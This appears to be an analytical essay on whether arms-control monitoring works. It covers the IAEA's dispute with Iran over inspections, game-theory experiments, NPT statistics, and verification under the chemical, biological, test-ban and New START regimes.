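The IAEA told its members in November that it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. The agency lacked the evidence to rule out diversion, which would be true even if every cylinder were still untouched in a tunnel.

The strikes and threats against Iran have surely made its refusal of inspections weaker evidence that it has diverted uranium than a refusal would have been before. Suppose other governments think there is a 20 per cent chance that Iran has diverted uranium, and that a state that had done so would certainly refuse inspection. If only one innocent state in ten would refuse in peacetime, a refusal would raise the probability to 71 per cent. If eight in ten would refuse while an enemy was threatening to bomb them, a refusal would raise it only to 24 per cent.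 These rates are illustrative, because no one can measure them.

### Two accounts of the standoff

Western governments say that Iran is using the war as an excuse to keep inspectors out. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) records that in September the United States, Britain, France and Germany acknowledged that safety concerns affected inspections, but argued that no technical or safety reason still kept inspectors out. At the November Board meeting, the same four accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Both they and the IAEA hold that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

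Iran's mission in Vienna claimed on 18 November that others could use inspectors' information to target Iranian facilities. The next day its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the agency could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (2026) adds that he described the suspension as a wartime security measure and said Iran had no problem with readmitting inspectors as before the war.

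Iran has reason to fear that what it tells inspectors could help an attacker. Trump said in September that the United States might soon hit Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz. The American government has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that the agency would work to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). That promise is less credible because American intelligence reportedly used UNSCOM in Iraq. For Iran, the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing secrets is now extreme, because the location of the uranium is both what inspectors most need to know and what would most help an attacker.

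Iran also points out that both wars began a day after the IAEA acted. The June 2025 war followed the Board's finding, and the February 2026 war followed a report of renewed activity near bombed sites. Attacks of that size take far longer than a day to prepare, so the agency's actions are very unlikely to have caused them. But those actions may have helped to justify the attacks, and a government that expects findings to be used this way has one more reason to keep inspectors from finding anything.

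In June 2025, Israel struck Iran while inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day. This casts doubt on the Jewish Press editorial's argument that openness is the surest protection against attack.

But fear of attack explains only part of Iran's conduct. Iran ended access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021 and failed for years to explain the particles at its undeclared sites, both before the strikes on its enrichment plants. It has also kept inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor, which the June 2025 attacks did not damage and whose location is publicly known. Iran's demand that the IAEA condemn the attacks is an even weaker justification. Grossi said on the first day of the 2025 strikes that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and in a statement the IAEA (2026) published in June 2026, he called such attacks "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo". He has avoided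 condemning the attackers by name, but the safeguards agreement does not make inspection depend on his doing so.

Both accounts can be partly true. Iran may be withholding access to protect what survived, to gain leverage in negotiations, and perhaps to keep open the option of building a weapon. An outsider would see the same refusal of access in each case.

Grossi has suggested gradual steps towards returning inspectors and reviving the Cairo agreement. The dilution proposed in the June memorandum would go further. Mixing the 440.9 kg with natural uranium to bring it down to 3.67 per cent would produce nearly nine tonnes of low enriched uranium, and the centrifuges in the earlier example would need months instead of days to enrich enough of it for a bomb. But Iran would first have to show inspectors where the uranium is.

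## What evidence shows that monitoring changes behaviour?

Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent while inspectors were visiting its plants. Perhaps it would have gone on to weapon grade without inspections, but there is no way to observe what it would have done.

People who say that monitoring works may mean that it detects cheating, deters cheating or makes agreements possible, and each claim needs different evidence. Testing detection requires a list of violations from a source other than the inspectors, so that one can count how many the inspectors found and how quickly. Any real list leaves out the violations that nobody has discovered. Testing deterrence requires comparing states, or people, that differ in their risk of exposure and in little else, because a state with a clean record may have complied only because it never wanted the weapon. Showing that monitoring makes agreements possible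 requires some sign that governments would have refused the deal without it.

### Games in the laboratory

Unlike historians, experimenters can change the quality of the evidence and leave everything else alone. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. In most sessions, a computer reversed one intended move in eight at random. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

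When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, no threat of retaliation could make cooperating worthwhile for a selfish player, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. When the benefit was larger, the threat of retaliation could make cooperation worthwhile, and people cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time. This is roughly what the theory of repeated games predicts, although many players always defected, even when it cost them money.

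Rare errors did not reduce cooperation, but more frequent ones did. In the sessions with the largest benefit, players cooperated 78 per cent of the time when the computer reversed no moves, 82 per cent when it reversed one in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Players adapted to the errors by being more patient. Where retaliation could sustain cooperation, they responded to a partner's first defection by cooperating again 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Over eight rounds at the higher error rate, a player who always means to cooperate has a 66 per cent chance of at least one accidental defection, so a partner who never forgave would have ended most relationships with such players. But some players exploited this patience by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping that their partner would blame the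 computer.

A later team successfully replicated the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, according to FORRT's entry on the paper in an atlas of replications. However, the experiment's errors reversed players' actual moves, and their partners lost points as a result, so the errors resembled accidental violations more than an inspector's false readings.

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) varied how subjects learned about each other's past moves. Subjects saw the moves perfectly, through a noisy signal that both players saw, or through noisy signals that each player saw alone. Cooperation survived in all three versions. With noisy signals, players used more complicated and more lenient strategies, which offset part of the damage from the noise. This is more encouraging than Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which private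 signals can trap two peaceful states in permanent conflict. But the states in that model are also unsure whether the other is aggressive by nature, and the experiment did not include that uncertainty.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*), tested Kydd's theory that two peaceful states can always reassure each other by cooperating first on something of moderate importance. The stakes must be low enough for a peaceful state to risk them, but high enough that an aggressive one would rather take its gain at once than wait. The 321 participants were at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer made each player either "benign", with Stag Hunt payoffs, or "hostile", with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or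 two in three). They played two rounds and saw each other's first move before choosing their second. The second round paid up to $1, and the first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of that amount to double it.

Kydd's mechanism worked, but weakly. Cooperation was a better sign that a player was benign when it was riskier. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of benign players did best when the first round had middling stakes, as he predicted. Yet even with high initial trust, both players cooperated in the second round at most 54 per cent of the time. With low trust and middling stakes, they failed to do so in 60 to 80 per cent of cases.

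Many players were too pessimistic. In one high-trust version, cooperating in the first round would have earned a benign player $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Across all the conditions in which a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43 per cent defected. Every player had perfect information about the partner's first move, so better monitoring of past conduct could not have helped. This is evidence against the idea that inspection alone produces trust.

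### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that using students strengthens their findings about the direction of the effects, because if officials reason more carefully than undergraduates, they should follow Kydd's logic more closely. By the same argument, the experiment may understate how often governments would manage to cooperate. They also cite research in which military officers and undergraduates made different choices, but doubt that it applies to a game as abstract as theirs.

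The low stakes are a larger problem. In the Harvard game, players lost 2 points, or about 7 cents, when a partner exploited them, and they took 1.3 seconds on average to decide. A government that misjudges an adversary can lose a war, and it usually has months, advisers and an intelligence service to help it decide. Players also could not refuse inspection and had no reason to worry about what else an inspector might see, so the experiments do not test the transparency-security trade-off.

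Laboratory experiments are still useful for checking whether people respond to incentives and noise in the direction assumed in the models, and people mostly do. But the percentages from these experiments should not be taken as evidence about real treaties, such as evidence that a treaty can tolerate a false alarm in one of every sixteen inspections.

### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce weapons programmes?

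*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out the optimists' case for the treaty. Only North Korea has left it, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But this evidence has what researchers call a selection problem, because the states least interested in nuclear weapons were also the most likely to join, and they might have behaved the same way without a treaty.

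If states that don't want a bomb are more likely to join a treaty, members can start weapons programmes at a much lower rate than outsiders even when the treaty has no effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and 20 want one. Of the 80, 75 join the treaty, and of the 20, only four join. Half of the states that want a bomb start a programme, whether or not they have joined. There are then two programmes among 79 members, or 2.5 per cent, and eight among 21 outsiders, or 38 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly credit the treaty with a fifteenfold reduction.

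Von Stein explains in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen* that a treaty has a real effect only if states that signed behave better than they would have without signing, or states that stayed out behave worse than they would have as members. She studied a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade. Once she accounted for the conditions that led states to sign, including some that researchers cannot observe directly, the promise itself did little to constrain them.

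Of the 13 earlier statistical studies listed in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), six linked the NPT to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In that paper, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for the possibility that states already less likely to seek nuclear weapons are more likely to join the treaty. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify it in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on that estimate and on other measures. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they put the yearly probability that a state would pursue nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

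The CSIS article calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any such study can settle the question. Matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be very influential to reverse their result. The desire for a bomb in the invented example is such a factor, though an extreme one. The data are also limited, because few states have sought nuclear weapons and they did so in secret. Changing the starting date of one or two programmes can alter a study's findings.

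Even a state's decision to join the treaty is hard to interpret. The state may never have wanted a bomb. It may have wanted one but signed because its allies insisted or because it needed the trade in nuclear technology. Or its leaders may have signed sincerely, but later leaders who wanted a bomb found that expelling the inspectors would reveal their intentions. The treaty constrains the last two kinds of state but not the first, and all three appear in the data as members without a bomb.

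The sixfold estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that the treaty reduces proliferation, and poor evidence of how much.

Monitoring may also affect states other than the one under inspection, because they learn from it what other states are doing. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, argues that states judge whether a treaty will last by its record, so they are more likely to comply after years with few violations and more likely to cheat when cheating is widespread. He supports this with data on members' weapons programmes and with Japan's repeated debates about whether to build a bomb. If he is right, an inspectorate that does its job well and exposes many violations could weaken the treaty, at least for a while.

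### Separating inspection from membership

A state that joins the treaty gets a legal promise, access to nuclear trade, pressure from allies and inspectors at roughly the same time, so comparisons of members with outsiders measure the combined effect. Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty and the IAEA must contribute through detection because neither has the power to enforce. Their argument is sensible, but it is based on how the institutions work and does not measure how much of the sixfold difference is due to inspection.

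Some members have the Additional Protocol and others do not, which allows a comparison, but the comparison suffers from selection bias because states choose whether to accept it. A government with a secret plant has good reason to refuse, while one with nothing to hide loses little by accepting. Comparing the two groups would therefore make the Protocol look effective even if it had no effect on behaviour.

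Comparing one state before and after it accepts the Protocol avoids part of this problem. South Korea's Protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, in connection with its first declaration under the new rules, the government admitted that its scientists had secretly carried out enrichment experiments four years earlier. The wider duty to declare seems to have led the government to admit this sooner. But this is a single case, and the experiments were small and already over, so it is better evidence of detection than of deterrence.

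Since approving the Protocol, the IAEA has found undeclared past nuclear activities in five states that the Carnegie Endowment (2012) lists: Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria. The agency's suspicions about Egypt came partly from openly published papers by Egyptian scientists.

### South Africa, Libya and Syria

Individual cases can show who found what and in what order. South Africa, Libya and Syria are useful to compare because inspectors arrived at a different stage in each.

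| State | When comprehensive safeguards began | Who first found evidence | When inspectors examined the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | September 1991, after it had dismantled its bombs | Soviet and American satellites, which photographed a test site in 1977 | From November 1991; the bomb work itself from 1993 |
| Libya | 1980, before it bought centrifuges | American and British intelligence, which had penetrated the smuggling network | From late December 2003, after Libya had renounced the programme |
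| Syria | 1992, before it began the reactor | Israeli intelligence, by spring 2007 | June 2008, nine months after Israel bombed the site |

South Africa had built six bombs with uranium from its own enrichment plant, which was outside safeguards. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and workers melted down the uranium before the country joined the treaty in July 1991. Inspectors then had to judge whether South Africa had declared all of it. They used years of operating records to calculate how much uranium-235 had entered the plant and left in its waste, and so how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, but the figures did not balance at first.

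In March 1993 de Klerk publicly revealed that the bombs had existed. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team, and South Africa let the team visit any site on reasonable request and interview the people who had worked there. The agency concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared stock.

This reconstruction is impressive, but it has limits. If a plant has produced 500 kg of uranium-235 and inspectors can reconstruct the total to within 5 per cent, the error could be as much as 25 kg, or one significant quantity. The conclusion also depended on South Africa's willingness to open its archives and let its staff talk. Inspectors in Iraq had wide legal powers in the same years but could not be as confident in their findings.

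South Africa's disarmament is little evidence of whether monitoring deters states from building weapons. Its government gave up the bomb as Cuban troops left neighbouring Angola, the Soviet threat faded and white rule neared its end, and it joined the treaty only afterwards. A statistical comparison would still record a weapons programme before South Africa joined and none after, which looks just like an effect of the treaty. Inspection did give the government a way to prove that it had disarmed. Without that proof, other states might have gone on suspecting a hidden bomb for years.

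Libya is much worse for the claim that safeguards deter. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement when it carried out undeclared work on uranium in the 1980s, and again when it began buying centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan in the 1990s. Inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactor and saw none of this. Khan's network also supplied drawings for a bomb. In March 2003 Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up their unconventional weapons. In October American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya diverted to an Italian port, and on 19 December Libya renounced the programme. IAEA inspectors arrived about a week later to find out what it had bought.

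American officials credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme, while others point to sanctions and to talks that had begun years earlier. Inspections hardly feature in either explanation. Inspectors mattered afterwards, because they could confirm what Libya gave up and trace the equipment to its suppliers.

Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor near Dair Alzour, in its eastern desert, without declaring it to the IAEA. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building and bombed it on 6 September 2007 without first telling the agency. The United States did not share its evidence with the IAEA until April 2008. By the time Syria allowed a single visit that June, it had cleared the wreckage and put up another building. Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered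 unlikely, and refused further access to the site.

The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. A tip before the attack might have let inspectors ask to see it intact, but Syria could have refused. Israel may also have feared that a request would give Syria time to start the reactor. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three other places with suspected links to the site and found many particles of natural uranium at one of them. Syria became more open after Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December. In October 2025, eighteen years after the bombing, Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* reported that the IAEA was restoring its inspection work in Syria.

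Safeguards did not stop Libya or Syria from cheating, but they probably influenced how the two countries cheated. Syria gave its reactor building false walls and a false roof to disguise its shape, and Libya had to rely on smugglers, who sent it incomplete equipment. Hiding a programme takes time and money, which may have kept some governments from ever starting one. These governments leave no case to study, so a list of exposed programmes will always understate deterrence.

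The record on detection is poor too. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, Syria and South Korea all did undeclared nuclear work while under comprehensive safeguards, and North Korea was the only case in which the inspectors' own measurements first exposed the main deception. None of the six had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so supporters of the Protocol can fairly say that only the older system has failed. But a state that planned to cheat would probably have refused the Protocol, so inspectors have had few chances to use it against a determined cheat.

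### Would governments have signed anyway?

The best evidence that monitoring makes agreements possible comes from agreements whose terms depended on the monitoring available. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors, and Israel gave up the Sinai passes only under a deal that put warning stations there. But other motives favoured the same terms. Some American officials wanted to keep testing underground even if inspectors could verify a ban, and Israel also received American aid.

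The history of test bans after 1963 suggests that monitoring alone is not enough. In 1996 governments opened a treaty for signature that bans underground tests as well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the network of about 300 sensor stations that now monitors for explosions and samples the air for traces of them. The network can detect far smaller tests than the instruments of 1963 could, but the treaty is still not in force because the United States and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so.

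## Why are some technologies easier to verify than others?

Sensors can detect a nuclear test from the other side of the world, but no instrument outside a building can show whether a fermenter inside is making vaccine or anthrax. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces such differences to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

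How easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones depends on what the technology looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed, and how quickly its owners could turn a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material with the same machines. When the two uses look alike, a state needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to know whether its partner is cheating.

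When a technology is integrated into a country's wider military and economy, inspectors would see more besides the banned weapon, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Nuclear plants are expensive, have few uses and usually stand apart from the rest of a country's forces, whereas drones are cheap and have many uses. An inspector who checks that a factory makes no armed drones might also learn about weak points in unarmed military drones, the factory's value as a wartime target and the design of a commercial power system.

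Agreement should be easiest when a technology has few uses and its military form is obvious, because states need little access and risk little by granting it. If the military form is hard to recognise but the uses are few, as with nuclear material, states need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them. With warships or tanks, which are easy to recognise but work alongside many other forces, states can rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go. If a technology is widespread and its military use is hard to recognise, it falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need more access than they can safely give.

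### Does the evidence fit?

Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 weapons technologies as high or low on both properties and studied what happened when states tried to limit them. Some technologies changed over time, so there were 29 cases. Both cases in the easiest group, where the military form was easy to recognise and the uses were few, produced agreements. Five cases fell in the dead zone, where the military form was hard to recognise and the uses were widespread: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, and that treaty has serious verification problems. States reached agreements in three of the six cases where the military form was hard to recognise but the uses were few. In the other 16 cases, the military form was easy to recognise but the uses were widespread, and eight of these produced limits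 without any cooperative monitoring.

Space technology is the most convincing example of how dual uses make verification harder. Early satellites did one job each, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. Three rounds of talks failed, although the same governments signed agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987.

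By contrast, long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so American satellites could find a site without revealing its purpose. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this explains why Washington stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman had credited the arms control agreement of that period to better satellites. Both changes happened within a decade, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

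The overall test is weaker evidence than the comparison of missiles and satellites. Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies knowing how the negotiations had ended. They made sharp predictions for only seven cases. For the other 22 they predicted "modest" prospects, which are compatible with many outcomes. To their credit, they left out components such as microprocessors, which no treaty limits and which would have added many easy confirmations in the dead zone.

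The danger of inspection also depends on more than integration. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear companies' secrets, but not that they would expose the army. Iran now fears that inspectors could help an enemy bomb its uranium. The technology is much the same, but Iran has more to fear from an attack.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons outright and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks members' declarations against data and inspections (OPCW, *Three Types of Inspections*).

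Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, their former weapons plants and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The lists reflect how much industry needs each chemical. Members may make sarin, a nerve agent, only in small quantities. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but factories use it in bulk to make plastics, so the rules for it are looser. Inspectors visit a sample of civilian plants to check that the equipment and records match the declarations. Chemical companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets.

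Checking declared chemical weapons stockpiles has worked very well, but finding undeclared weapons is much harder. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agent, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a search, called a challenge inspection, of any place in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the search only by a three-quarters vote. Inspectors may give as little as 12 hours' notice before they reach the country, but the state can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A cheating state could therefore have five days to clean up the site, though inspectors can watch vehicles leaving for part of that time.

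No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, including the United States, which repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention. An accuser has to name a place, which may reveal an intelligence source, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing there. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that a state is violating the convention at a site, and that a guilty state has a 50 per cent chance of removing the evidence before inspectors arrive. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think a violation is 67 per cent likely, but other governments may consider the matter closed.

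After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. Russia could have vetoed a UN Security Council decision but not a challenge inspection. But Syria would have had several days to prepare, and it had already misled inspectors for years.

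Syria had joined the convention in 2013 to avoid air strikes after an earlier attack near Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but had doubts about the declaration from 2014 on. By March 2026 they had resolved only 7 of 26 open questions, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

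After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government wanted the inspectors' help, but finding the weapons was still difficult. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the new authorities to leave the cylinders in place, then waited for safe access. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders were removed from the base on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

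In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, which the OPCW's head said confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In early November inspectors identified more equipment that they believe belonged to the weapons programme, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) was therefore too optimistic in describing the May discovery as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts.

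### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. Members have agreed to report each year on facilities such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports that the others send. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

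The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside institutes that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the cause until Russia let scientists investigate in the 1990s.

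An inspectorate for biological weapons could not simply copy the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, because germs reproduce. If a bacterium divides every half hour, one cell can become about a trillion in 20 hours, with a total weight of roughly a gram. A state could destroy its stock before a visit, keep one vial in a freezer and grow a new supply within days. Inspectors would have to look for other signs, such as equipment for drying germs into a fine powder, or a plant much larger than its stated product requires.

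From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random, and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. The talks ended without an agreement.

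Supporters replied that the visits only had to make cheating harder and riskier, not detect every violation. But weeks after the rejection, American journalists revealed that US agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs. Officials called both projects defensive, but an inspector would have struggled to tell whether they were, and the US government did not want inspectors to see the work. The case fits the dead zone well, though the new administration's distrust of arms control and other countries' objections to export controls also made agreement difficult.

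### Nuclear tests

A nuclear test is much easier to observe than a weapons laboratory because it shakes the ground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 therefore relies mainly on remote sensors and requires few declarations. Its network detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and very low-pitched sound in the air, and it also takes air samples.

Seismologists can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake by the seismic waves it produces. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other. An explosion therefore produces strong compression waves but relatively weak surface waves. Radioactive gas can then show whether the explosion was nuclear.

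The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than a kiloton, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, and two weeks later a station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon. The network found none after the second test, in 2009, so the evidence that that explosion was nuclear came mainly from its size and location.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, so nobody can yet demand an on-site inspection. If it were, a member could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event, and at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve. In 2019 and 2020 American officials accused Russia of carrying out very small secret tests, which Russia denied. The treaty's monitoring network cannot reliably detect tests that small, so its data could not settle the dispute. In 2023 Russia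 withdrew its ratification of the treaty.

### American and Russian strategic weapons

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged detailed lists twice a year, gave each missile a unique number and told each other when missiles moved. Each government could check much of this by satellite.

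Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose. Covers over the warheads let the inspectors count them without learning how they worked. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared. If inspectors checked ten at random each year, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false declaration in the first year, and an 88 per cent chance within two years.

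The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions hindered its own inspectors. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. Russia promised to respect the limits, but both sides stopped sharing their lists.

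New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no new treaty replaced it. Missiles had not become harder to recognise or more widespread since the treaty took effect in 2011. But the war in Ukraine had made Russia less willing to admit American inspectors and the two governments less willing to cooperate. Vaynman and Volpe's two properties do not account for this change in willingness.

### Five regimes compared

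The table compares these four regimes with IAEA safeguards. Warning time here means roughly how long other states would have to respond if they noticed a violation at its start. The entries for the four regimes are rough judgements, since none of them publishes figures like the IAEA's conversion times.

| Regime | Scarce input | Visibility | Secrets exposed by inspectors | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
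| IAEA safeguards | Plutonium and enriched uranium | High at declared plants, low at hidden centrifuge plants | Plant designs; possible targets if an attack is likely | Days to weeks for separated plutonium or high enriched uranium, months for low enriched |
| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients, though industry uses many of them | Low without inspectors | Companies' processes, some military sites | Weeks to months for a large stock |
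| Biological weapons | Almost none, since germs multiply | Very low | Drug companies' processes, biodefence work | Days to weeks |
| Nuclear test ban | Weapon material and a suitable site | High, except for very small tests | Few from remote sensors, more from a visit | Little or none, since the tester has its results at once |
| New START | Missiles, submarines and bombers | High for launchers, low for warheads | Base routines and warhead numbers | Weeks to months to load stored warheads, years to build launchers |

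A violation that is easy to detect can still give other states little warning. The monitoring network can report a nuclear test within hours, but by then the state that carried it out has learned whether its bomb works. New missiles take years to build, so a late discovery does less harm. Biological weapons are the hardest to verify because a state can cheat quickly, with little scarce material and few visible signs.

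### When better sensors make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that some improvements in sensors will make agreements less likely because they worsen the transparency-security trade-off.

Satellites make verification easier because a state can use them without permission, so relying on them to verify a treaty gives away little that the other side could not already see. In the earlier illustration of Coe and Vaynman's model, a detection probability of 0.18 was enough to deter cheating. If new satellites raise a state's own chance of detecting cheating from 0.10 to 0.20, it no longer needs inspectors. Cheap commercial satellites also let a government publish proof of a violation without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

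A state needs another country's consent to place monitoring instruments there, and the host will want to know what else they record. Vaynman calls the solution "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what an instrument collects and prove that the limit holds. A fixed camera with a known resolution offers a lot of this control. A human inspector offers less, because he can look at other things and nobody can check what he remembers. A drone offers very little, because it can change course and its owner would have to reveal sensitive technology to prove that it won't.

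In the same illustration, the host could safely allow access that gave the other side up to a 0.40 probability of detection. If a fixed camera gives 0.30 and a drone gives 0.50, the host should accept the camera and refuse the drone. Even ordinary aircraft have raised worries about revealing too much. The Open Skies Treaty let members photograph each other's territory from agreed flights, but the United States left in November 2020. Critics had claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure, though many experts doubted that the United States should withdraw.

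Artificial intelligence can help a state search its own satellite images for hidden missiles. But it may make joint inspections harder, because software can combine one harmless-looking detail with thousands of others, so the host no longer knows what to hide. A cheating state could also use AI to forge satellite images, or mark a tank so that image-recognition software mistakes it for a delivery truck. Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely overall. AI systems have improved greatly since 2021, so her examples of their mistakes may be out of date, but a more capable system can infer more secrets from the same inspection.

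3D printing could hinder or help arms control. A state might quickly print parts to restore weapons it had disabled, but it could also use the printers' digital files to prove what a factory had made without opening the whole plant to inspectors. These arguments concern possible uses, since only satellites, among the technologies Vaynman considers, had a long record in arms control when she wrote.

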